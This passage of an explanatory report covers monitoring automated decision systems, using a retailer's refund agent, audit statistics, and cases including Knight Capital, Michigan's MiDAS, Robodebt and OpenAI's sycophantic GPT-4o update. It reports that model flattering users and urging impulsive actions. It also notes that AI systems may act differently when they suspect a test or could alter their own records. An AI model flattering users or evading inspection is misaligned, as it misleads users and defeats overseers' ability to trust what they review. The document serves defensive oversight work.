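| Limit on total exposure | A $2 million limit on the account where the shares built up, with no link to anything that could stop orders |
| Automatic stop | None for SMARS, although one trading group had a stop for some of its strategies |
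| Monitoring | A screen that gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in about a second. A stop at that level might have interrupted normal trading, since the account held other positions too. Even a stop at $200 million would have triggered in under a minute and a half. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, the loss would have been limited to about $14 million.

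Knight also missed chances to find and contain the fault. Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers looked for the cause while SMARS remained connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there as well and made the losses worse.

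The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and criticised it for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. An enforced cap on the whole firm's exposure could have limited both that loss and the later one, even if nobody had predicted their causes.

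## Setting the audit sample

Payout limits will not catch the fault that causes errors in 1% of refunds, so the retailer has to find it through review. Each day, a clerk can examine a random sample of refunds.

Let the audit rate q be the share of actions that the retailer draws for review, and let reviewer sensitivity s be the probability that a reviewer recognises a harmful action when examining it. Each harmful action then leads to a catch with probability qs. If every action has the same chance, independently of the others, the mean number of harmful actions up to and including the first catch is:

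1/(qs)

Rolling a die works the same way. The chance of a six is 1/6, so the first six takes six rolls on average.

Suppose the retailer audits 40 refunds a day, or 2% of the total, and the clerk recognises 80% of the wrong ones. Then qs is 0.016, and the agent pays an average of 62.5 wrong refunds, up to and including the first one caught. These cost £2,500 and take 3.1 days to accumulate. At a minute each, the audits take only 40 minutes a day.

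The number of wrong refunds before the first catch varies widely by chance. Half of all faults produce 43 or fewer, but one in twenty produces more than about 186. That many refunds cost £7,440 and take over nine days to accumulate. A retailer that wants to know whether it can survive a fault should plan for the larger number.

The formula doesn't include the agent's speed or the share of refunds that are wrong. A fault that spoils only two refunds a day also costs £2,500 on average by the time the audit first catches it, but that takes a month. By then the retailer can no longer recall most of the money, so a mild fault could leave it with a larger loss than a severe one, after it recovers what it can.

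The retailer can therefore also choose its audit rate to fit the undo deadline. If a share p of actions is harmful, the chance that reviewers catch nothing in N actions is:

(1 − pqs)^N

The payment provider allows recalls for three days, during which the agent pays 6,000 refunds. With 40 audits a day, the clerk has only a 62% chance of catching the fault before the first wrong refund can no longer be recalled. Raising that to 95% would take about 125 audits, or two hours of work, a day. Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, used the same condition in 1943 to decide how many factory goods to inspect, according to *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011). Dodge assumed that inspectors miss nothing, so his version omits s.

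### Waiting for the audit and the response

The agent keeps paying wrong refunds while the one that the clerk will recognise waits for its audit, and again while people respond. If h is the harm from each harmful action, w the mean wait for an audit and R the response delay, the mean damage is:

D = h/(qs) + r(w + R)

If refunds wait a day for their audit and the response takes four hours, as it did last time, these delays add about £930 of damage, bringing the total to £3,430. A larger sample would not reduce this added damage, which grows with the agent's speed. If the agent worked ten times as fast and the retailer still audited 2% of refunds, the damage up to the first catch would stay at £2,500, but the delays would add £9,330.

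Responding to a problem can take much longer than detecting it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Drawing too many audits can slow detection. Suppose the retailer draws 50 refunds a day and the clerk can examine only 40. After 30 days, 300 refunds are waiting, and if the clerk takes the oldest first, each new one waits seven and a half days. The higher audit rate cuts the damage done before the first bad refund is drawn to £2,000, but the wait adds £6,000. The retailer would do better to drop from the sample the 10 refunds a day that the clerk can't examine.

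Pistillo and colleagues see a similar danger at AI companies. At Anthropic, software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week. Other software filters and summarises the flags, and people then review about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, reviewing them at that pace would take nearly two years. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the company could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster.

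### A fixed number of reviewers

Few organisations hire reviewers in step with the speed of their software. If the clerks can complete C audits a day and the agent takes a actions a day, the audit rate is C/a, and the mean damage up to the first catch becomes:

ah/(Cs)

With 40 audits a day, doubling the agent's speed to 4,000 refunds a day now doubles the damage to £5,000. The clerk sees as many wrong refunds a day as before, so the first catch still takes 3.1 days, but the agent makes twice as many mistakes in that time.

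Asking the clerk to hurry may not help either. If the clerk examined 80 refunds in the same 40 minutes but recognised only 40% of the wrong ones, Cs and the damage would be unchanged. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which discusses the control of AI output where errors are costly, makes the same point about review in general. When reviewing everything would take more time than the reviewers have, they leave some output unreviewed or examine each item less thoroughly.

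Software teams have already run into this limit. They usually review a proposed change, called a pull request, before accepting it. This is a form of prior approval, but it draws on the same limited reviewer time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose developers produced more pull requests with AI. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

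In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) looked for signs that AI reviewers relieve review pressure and found no support for the idea that they eliminate it. This is weak evidence against AI reviewers because interviews suggested that teams may adopt them when already overloaded.

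The retailer can estimate how many audits are worth paying for. At £15 an hour each audit costs 25p, so one more audit a day costs k = £91.25 a year. If it expects F faults a year, the number of daily audits that minimises the combined cost of audits and damage up to the first catch is:

C = √(Fah / (sk))

With four faults a year, this comes to about 66 audits a day. The retailer would then spend about £6,000 a year on audits and lose about £6,000 to faults, a total of £12,000. With 40 audits a day, it would spend £3,650 and lose £10,000, a total of £13,650. If the number of refunds quadrupled, the best number of audits and the losses would only double. This calculation is based only on average losses, so a retailer with little cash might reasonably buy more audits.

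Concentrating the audits reduces the damage more than adding a few. If the retailer uses all 40 audits on a staged release that handles 5% of refunds, it audits 40% of the refunds in that release, and the mean damage falls from £2,500 to £125.

### False alarms

The agent makes two mistakes even on a normal day, and the clerk catches one about every 31 days. If the retailer stops the agent at the first confirmed error, it will have about one false alarm a month.

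It could instead wait for two confirmed errors within three days. If the clerk catches errors at random at an average of λ a day, and the rule requires two within d days, the mean time to an alarm is:

(1/λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − e^(−λd)))

On normal days λ is 0.032, so a false alarm occurs about once a year. During the fault, when the agent makes 22 mistakes a day, λ is 0.352 and the alarm takes 7.2 days to go off. By then, the damage averages £5,760.

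| Rule | False alarms | Mean time to alarm during the fault | Mean damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed error | About one a month | 2.8 days | £2,270 |
| Two within three days | About one a year | 7.2 days | £5,760 |

The one-error rule takes 2.8 days here, less than the earlier 3.1, because an ordinary mistake can also set off the alarm during a fault.

With four faults a year, the slower rule costs about £14,000 more and avoids about eleven false alarms, so it is worth using only if each false alarm costs more than about £1,300. Pausing a refund agent for an hour would probably cost much less, but shutting down a factory could easily cost more.

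### CUSUM

The two-error rule leaves out useful evidence. The clerk normally finds one error a month, so three errors at four-day intervals are quite suspicious, but they don't trigger the rule because no two of them fall within three days.

A more general method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that earlier control charts used only the latest measurement and could be slow to detect small changes. CUSUM keeps a running score that rises when a result is more likely during a fault than in normal operation, and falls when it is less likely. The score never drops below zero, so months of good results cannot offset the signs of a new fault.

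Each audit changes the score by the natural logarithm of how many times more likely its result is with the fault than without it. Wrong refunds are 11 times as common during the retailer's fault (1.1% instead of 0.1%), so a confirmed error adds ln 11, or about 2.4. An audit that finds no error subtracts 0.008, so a day of 40 audits with no errors subtracts 0.32. The retailer raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold, say 3.8.

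After two errors three days apart, the score is 2.4 − 0.96 + 2.4 = 3.84, which triggers the alarm. Two errors four days apart bring it to only 3.52, which does not, but a third error another four days later raises it to 4.64. CUSUM therefore detects three errors at four-day intervals, which the two-error rule misses.

With the threshold set to produce the same number of false alarms as the two-error rule, CUSUM detects the fault in about 7.0 days instead of 7.2. The improvement is small because the clerk catches so few errors that there is little evidence to accumulate. A simple rule that staff understand may be the better choice until the retailer audits many more refunds.

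### Lorden's bound

There is a limit to how far a cleverer rule could improve on this. In 1971 Gary Lorden considered how quickly any rule could detect a change in the worst case, if false alarms occurred no more than once in γ observations on average. When γ is very large, the mean delay, measured in observations, is at least about:

ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀)

D(P₁‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average amount that one observation adds to the CUSUM score once the fault has begun. It is unrelated to the damage D. As Veeravalli and Banerjee recount, Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become extremely rare. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure if the observations are independent and their probabilities before and after the change are known.

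The formula can mislead when errors are rare. During the retailer's fault, each audit adds an average of 0.0131 to the score. One false alarm a year is one per 14,600 audits, and ln 14,600 is about 9.6, so the formula gives a minimum delay of 9.6 / 0.0131, or about 730 audits, which takes 18 days. Yet the two-error rule has a delay of only 7.2 days.

Lorden's proof is sound, but it applies only in the limit as γ goes to infinity, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes the result as asymptotic. One year between false alarms is far from that limit. If the retailer treats each day's 40 audits as a single observation, the formula gives 11 days instead of 18, even though the agent and the audits are the same. The difference would be negligible only if false alarms were far rarer.

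The formula can also be far too optimistic. The preprint *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied it to detecting when a language model starts making things up. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (pieces of words), the formula gave a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they missed more than two-thirds of all cases. Counting the missed cases raised the delay to 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detector's scoring, which used less than a quarter of the information in the data. An organisation can learn more by simulating its own alarm rule on its own error rates than by using the formula.

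### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the clerk audits 40 refunds a day for 30 days and finds no errors. The rule of three, an approximation, says that if reviewers find no errors in n audits, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

For the retailer's 1,200 audits the limit is 0.25%, assuming that the clerk recognises every error. If the clerk recognises only 80% of errors (s = 0.8), the limit rises to 3/(ns), or about 0.31%. The agent could then be paying six wrong refunds a day, worth £250, even if the audits found no errors all month. A month without errors in the audits also wouldn't rule out a rare, enormous mistake like the £218,450 refund.

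A small sample can miss a substantial rate of harm. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on office tasks and counted the runs that did damage. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate extended to 37%, and for those with none in 16 runs it extended to 21%. On one task the agent did damage in four of 32 runs. If that is its true rate, a single test run would miss the problem seven times out of eight, and eight runs would miss it about a third of the time.

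An organisation can reverse the calculation to work out how many audits it needs for a good chance of finding at least one failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) does this for audits in which independent experts question an AI company's researchers to see whether they understand work that AI did for them. The table gives the paper's figures and adds a row for the refund fault. That row uses 0.8%, because the fault spoils 1% of refunds and the clerk recognises 80% of those.

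| Share of random audits that would reveal a failure | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.8% (refund fault) | 87 | 287 | 574 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would very probably reveal a widespread lack of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect. The retailer needs 574 audits for the same confidence, or about two weeks' work at 40 a day.

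### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

After confirming an error, the retailer could check more refunds for a while, rather than ignore the error or shut down the agent. Dodge's 1943 plan, known as CSP-1, does this for goods on a production line. Inspectors check every item until they have found a set number in a row without a defect. They then check only a random share, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a defect.

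The retailer could follow the same plan by auditing 2% of refunds after payment, and switching to prior approval of every refund when the clerk finds an error. If the clerk never misses an error and a steady share p of refunds is wrong, the long-run share that the clerk checks is:

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^i)

The table uses an i of 500.

| Refunds wrong before checks | Refunds checked | Refunds still wrong after checks |
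|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (normal) | 3.3% | 0.10% |
| 0.6% | 29% | 0.42% |
| 1.1% (during the fault) | 84% | 0.18% |

The plan lets through the most errors when a fault affects a moderate share of refunds. With a larger fault, the clerk soon has to return to checking every refund and will rarely find 500 correct ones in a row until somebody fixes the fault. The share of refunds still wrong after checks peaks at about 0.43%. Dodge called this peak the average outgoing quality limit.

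False alarms are cheap under this plan. When there is no fault, the clerk finds an error about every 25 days and then checks around 650 refunds, which costs about £160 and doesn't stop the agent. During the fault, however, full checks would take 33 hours of work a day, so the retailer would need extra staff on call or have to leave customers waiting.

Dodge's limit also depends on a steady error rate. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a higher one. With the retailer's settings, Hryniewicz's formula for this limit gives 8.9%, about twenty times Dodge's. The error rate would reach 8.9% only if an opponent submitted nothing but false claims while the clerk was sampling and nothing but honest ones while the clerk was checking everything. On average, 49 false claims would get through before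 the clerk caught one, and 500 honest refunds would follow. No software fault behaves like that, but a group of fraudsters who noticed when refunds slowed down might come closer.

CSP-1 returns to full checks whenever inspectors find a defect, so it can switch between full checks and sampling inconveniently often. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a version that returns to full checks only if inspectors find another defect within the next k items, much like the retailer's two-error rule. That version reacts more slowly when quality suddenly drops, so they proposed another in which inspectors also check the next four items after each defect.

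More recent work supports the general idea of adjusting the number of checks to the latest results. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) develops a form of CUSUM that skips observations when recent ones look normal. In simulations, it performed significantly better than skipping observations at random. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that a related method cut the number of observations by more than half while lengthening the delay by no more than 10%. That result is for measurements that vary around an average, so the reduction could be smaller for refunds, where a single correct refund reveals almost nothing.

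### Random and risk-weighted samples

Software could also flag suspicious refunds for the clerk, such as large ones or those to new customers. Suppose it flags 200 of the 2,000 daily refunds, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones caused by the fault. The next table compares three ways to use 40 audits, both for this fault and for a different one that affects only refunds the software does not flag.

| How the retailer uses its 40 audits | Mean damage if 12 of 20 wrong refunds are flagged | Mean damage if none is flagged |
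|---|---|---|
| All at random | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| All on flagged refunds | £420 | No limit, since audits never find it |
| 20 on flagged refunds, 20 on the rest | £780 | £4,500 |

Splitting the audits between flagged and randomly chosen cases keeps most of the benefit of flagging and gives the retailer a chance to catch faults it did not foresee. Bodkin and colleagues also suggest choosing some audits at random so that auditors can follow trends, but they note that risk cues become important for early detection when failures are rare.

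The retailer also has to keep the two groups separate when it estimates the overall error rate. If the clerk finds one wrong refund among 20 flagged ones, this suggests about 5% of flagged refunds are wrong, not 5% of all refunds.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

All of these estimates depend on reviewer sensitivity, the share of errors in audited refunds that the clerk catches. Ordinary audits cannot measure it because they leave no record of the errors the clerk missed. The retailer can measure it with the planted refunds it already uses to time detection, by mixing them with the refunds awaiting audit and counting how many the clerk catches.

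Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, give two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must test samples without being told the correct results. Apollo has similarly planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

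Reviewers can catch a much smaller share of errors than the retailer's 80%. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. If the clerk recognised only 30% of errors, the mean damage up to the first catch would be about £6,700 instead of £2,500.

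A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the retailer plants 20 wrong refunds and the clerk recognises 16, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. The mean damage could then be between about £2,100 and £3,600.

Planting many errors would narrow that range but could change how the clerk works. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers in 540 sessions where Claude checked drafts containing planted errors. The reviewers checked more when told errors were more common. When told the error rate was 5%, 54% checked every line.

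People may well react the same way. The retailer's clerk audits 40 refunds a day and normally sees a wrong one about every 25 days. If the retailer planted one every day, about one in 40 audited refunds would be wrong instead of one in 1,000, and the clerk would have good reason to look harder. Planting one a week would keep the rate to about one in 220, but the retailer would need 20 weeks to plant 20. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends also tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the system, which could reveal a clerk who has stopped looking carefully between tests.

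### Deterrence

Audits can improve people's work even when they find nothing. A clerk who knows a manager will check one refund in fifty, but not which one, has a reason to be careful with all fifty. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Customers who know the retailer audits some claims might also make fewer false ones.

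A faulty software update produces the same wrong refunds whether or not anyone audits them. An AI agent may act differently if its instructions mention audits, but the retailer would have to test whether this makes it more accurate. Apart from that possible effect, auditing software only provides information. If the clerk catches the same mistake with kitchen appliances every three days but nobody corrects the agent's instructions, the retailer recovers £40 each time but keeps losing £800 a day.

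## Finding the harms that reviewers will miss

The sampling formulas assume that a reviewer who examines a harmful action has some chance of recognising it. If the clerk has no chance of recognising the fault, the retailer could audit all 2,000 refunds every day and never find it.

An average sensitivity can hide a type of harm that reviewers never catch. Suppose the agent sometimes refunds the wrong amount and sometimes refunds goods that the customer never sent back. The clerk recognises 80% of the wrong amounts but none of the refunds for unreturned goods, because the clerk sees only the records that the agent saw. If a test used equal numbers of each, the measured sensitivity would be 40%, which implies that a fault costs £5,000 up to the first catch. A fault that caused wrong amounts would cost only £2,500, and audits would never catch a fault that caused refunds for unreturned goods.

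### Why careful reviewers approve harmful actions

Sometimes the reviewer relies on the same faulty measure of success as the system. Suppose the retailer adjusts its agent to raise customer satisfaction, and a manager then reviews refunds by reading the satisfaction scores. If a customer receives £40 for a kettle they kept, the refund will look like a success. Reading more scores would make the manager more confident without revealing the mistake.

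Other harms appear months later. Suppose the agent starts refusing honest claims that arrive without a photograph. The refusals follow the written policy, so a clerk who checks them the next day finds nothing wrong. The customers buy their next kettle elsewhere, and the retailer sees the loss in the following year's sales, where it is hard to separate from everything else that affected sales.

Actions may also be acceptable one at a time but harmful together. A customer who claims a £40 refund on each of thirty orders takes £1,200, though each claim might look reasonable. If the clerk audits a random 2% of refunds, the sample has an 88% chance of including at most one of the thirty, so the clerk will probably see no pattern. The retailer could instead pick customers at random and review all their claims, but that would miss a group that spread its claims over thirty accounts.

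In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that a person can approve dozens of steps without ever approving the outcome, and blames this for several well-known failures of AI agents. People can make this mistake, but the examples illustrate it poorly. In one, an Amazon coding tool caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a cloud environment. A reviewer who saw that deletion on its own would have had good reason to object.

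The people affected often notice what reviewers miss, as the tips in ACFE's fraud survey show. But some of them cannot complain, and staff may not believe those who do. If the refund agent marks a refused claim as suspected fraud, the help desk may see the customer's protests as further attempts to cheat.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and made it sycophantic, or too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

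OpenAI had made several changes to the model, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The tests before release, including an A/B test, generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. An A/B test gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also used in training. A trial with ten times as many users would have measured more precisely how much they liked the model.

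Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its figures showed that users had reacted well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, since testers presumably have vague doubts about some updates that turn out fine. But the testers' impressions were perhaps the only check that relied neither on ratings nor on a list of known faults, which was a good reason to investigate before release.

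| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and, late at night, changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI recognised the fault in about three days and removed it in about five, which is quick for a harm that its tests could not detect. The new instructions reduced much of the effect before the slower rollback was complete. But the rollback changed only later answers, so it did not help anyone who had already resigned or cut off a relative on the model's advice.

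OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but less with users who stay grateful for bad advice. The company also added tests for sycophancy and said that testers' concerns could block a release even when the metrics looked good. Letting testers' concerns block a release may be more useful than the sycophancy tests, because the next fault may have nothing to do with flattery.

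### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how it worked. When an employer's records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. The system could not assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake.

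A fraud finding triggered a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. The agency then took tax refunds and wages from those who did not pay. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, neglected the agency's messages after her benefits ended in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. She did not reply, and a year later the agency found on that basis that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

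The agency eventually reviewed its fraud cases from the period, which involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 70% overall. The higher figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, described in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

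Human involvement did not solve the problem. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but the District Court notes that they used the same decision rules as the computer. This may explain much of the 44%, although the investigators' cases may also have differed from the rest. The agency could have discovered the fault with a small sample. If it had picked ten of the computer's findings at random and checked whether each claimant had meant to deceive, there was more than a 99% chance that at least five would have been wrong. Checking all 40,195 findings against the decision rules, however, might have found almost nothing wrong.

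The fault was harder to see because a jump in fraud findings looked like progress to the agency. Its consultants had advised it to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination", and to offer claimants fewer answers that would clear them. They also recommended that an examiner review the computer's decisions, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. But the agency let the computer decide nearly two-thirds of the unappealed cases on its own.

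The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes several missed warnings. A lawyer at the agency testified to advising against the fraud rules, but the advice "went unheeded". The director said she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS, despite bad press. When people called the collections line to question a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The director turned off the automatic findings after 22 months, when staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A few weeks later, the US Department of Labor warned the agency that a computer could not make these decisions, and the agency disputed the warning.

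Even a prompt complaint could take most of a year to succeed. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It cancelled the finding on 30 September, almost ten months after making it, because it had concluded that he was entitled to his benefits.

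By early 2019, the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about $520 each. It was still looking for about 500 others, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The refunds returned what the agency had collected, but the accusations also did other harm. Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, listing the agency's demand among her debts, and the agency did not issue a new decision on her case until February 2017.

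In January 2024, after a legal battle of nearly nine years, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people (Bridge Michigan, 2024). They were only about 8% of the 40,000 people whom the agency says it wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The claimants' lawyer said the 3,200 would receive more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event.

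### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that began in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016. The scheme spread annual income from tax records evenly over the year, even though benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined this central flaw in its 2023 *Report*.

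Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for the next six, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging the income over the year gave A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$13,000. They then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. A reviewer who repeated the calculation would have got the same answer.

Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who in 2021 approved a settlement with the people affected, said that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures do not show how many people owed nothing. Some had received too much in benefits, but averaging could not establish who they were or how much they owed, so a debt calculated by averaging alone had no legal basis.

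Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. Complaints multiplied from late 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using averaging in other cases for another 32 months. It stopped in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. The tribunal could correct the debts of people who appealed, but its rulings did not change the rule for everyone else.

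The 2021 settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, mainly in place of interest, and did not compensate people for distress. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Checks that do not repeat the reviewer's mistake

The retailer can compare the agent's decisions with an outcome that it has not trained or adjusted the agent to improve, such as the number of returned goods that reach its warehouse. If the agent refunds 500 kettles and only 430 arrive, the retailer has found a problem that satisfaction scores would not show. Michigan had a comparable measure in its appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals upheld the finding of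 fraud in only 8% of cases. People who appeal are not typical, so this is not an overall error rate, but such a low figure was reason to investigate.

The warehouse count would miss honest customers whose claims the agent refused. It would also become less independent if the retailer started adjusting the agent to improve the count.

The retailer can find some of those refusals by using a comparison group. Suppose clerks decide a random 5% of claims, about 100 a day, without seeing what the agent would have done. After a week they have refused 21 of 700, whereas the agent would have refused 56 at its usual rate. The retailer then has good reason to look more closely at the agent's refusals.

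This method reveals differences between the groups but not the errors they share. Michigan could not safely have used its investigators as the standard, because 44% of their unappealed findings were also wrong. A comparison also needs a suitable measure, as OpenAI's test showed. If the retailer only compares each version of its agent with the previous one, it could miss the gradual deterioration that concerns Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

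For harms that take time to appear, the retailer can follow up with a random sample of customers. It might contact 200 of them three months after refusing their claims, ask what happened and consider any new evidence. The main weakness is that some people will not reply. Suppose 120 do, and the retailer finds that it wrongly refused six of them, or 5%. If it also wrongly refused 20% of the 80 who did not reply, the true rate for all 200 is 11%. This is a realistic concern, since several of the Michigan agency's letters to one claimant came back undelivered between 2014 and 2016.

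Following up late also delays detection. A fault that costs £800 a day would do £72,000 of damage in the 90 days before the retailer followed up with any customers. The retailer could contact some customers after two weeks and others after three months, to catch harms that appear early sooner.

People also need a complaints channel that the operator does not control. An independent reviewer can reopen the facts instead of repeating the original decision. Government Technology describes a Michigan claimant named Kester whom MiDAS accused of fraud even though he had accurately reported that he quit his job. At his hearing, the agency conceded that he had not committed fraud. The reviewer should also count how many complaints of each kind succeed and be able to pause the system. Otherwise, the reviewer may correct hundreds of cases one by one while the fault continues.

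An independent complaint route will still miss people who do not know the system harmed them, or who lack the time or confidence to object. It also depends on honest information from the operator. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and accepted that its debts were accurate, given the information the government held. The Royal Commission later found that government departments had misled the Ombudsman.

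If a system can detect inspection or alter its own records, the sampling estimates are no longer valid, because the actions reviewers see may not represent the rest. The retailer should therefore take its figures from the payment service and the warehouse rather than from records the agent can change.

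## Judging whether repeated correction keeps total loss small

So far the retailer has dealt with one fault at a time. In practice it would correct its agent repeatedly, and each new version could introduce new faults. It therefore also needs to know whether its total loss will stay acceptable over months or years.

Paul Christiano proposed a way to think about this in 2021. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long period. The period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate his definition using three quantities:

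- ρ is the most that the choice made in any single decision can matter, here in pounds;
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect; and
- T is the total number of decisions. (In earlier sections T was the correction delay, but here it counts decisions, not time.)

The goal is to keep total loss within O(ρk√T) of the loss from an aligned system, meaning one that does what its operators want. Here O(ρk√T) means at most some fixed multiple of ρk√T. The square root matters most because quadrupling the number of decisions, T, only doubles the permitted excess, which halves the average excess per decision.

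Christiano measures the loss from a decision by supposing that the system makes it and behaves perfectly from then on. If the agent pays a false claim and the customer posts the trick on a forum, the loss from that refund includes any later losses that even a perfect agent could not have prevented.

Regret is the gap between a system's total loss and that of some standard of comparison. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, use a common definition, in which the standard is the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If the best fixed refund policy would have lost £30,000 over a year and the agent lost £50,000, the agent's regret is £20,000. Low regret does not guarantee low harm, because even the best fixed policy may do a lot of harm.

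### Adding up the cost of each decision

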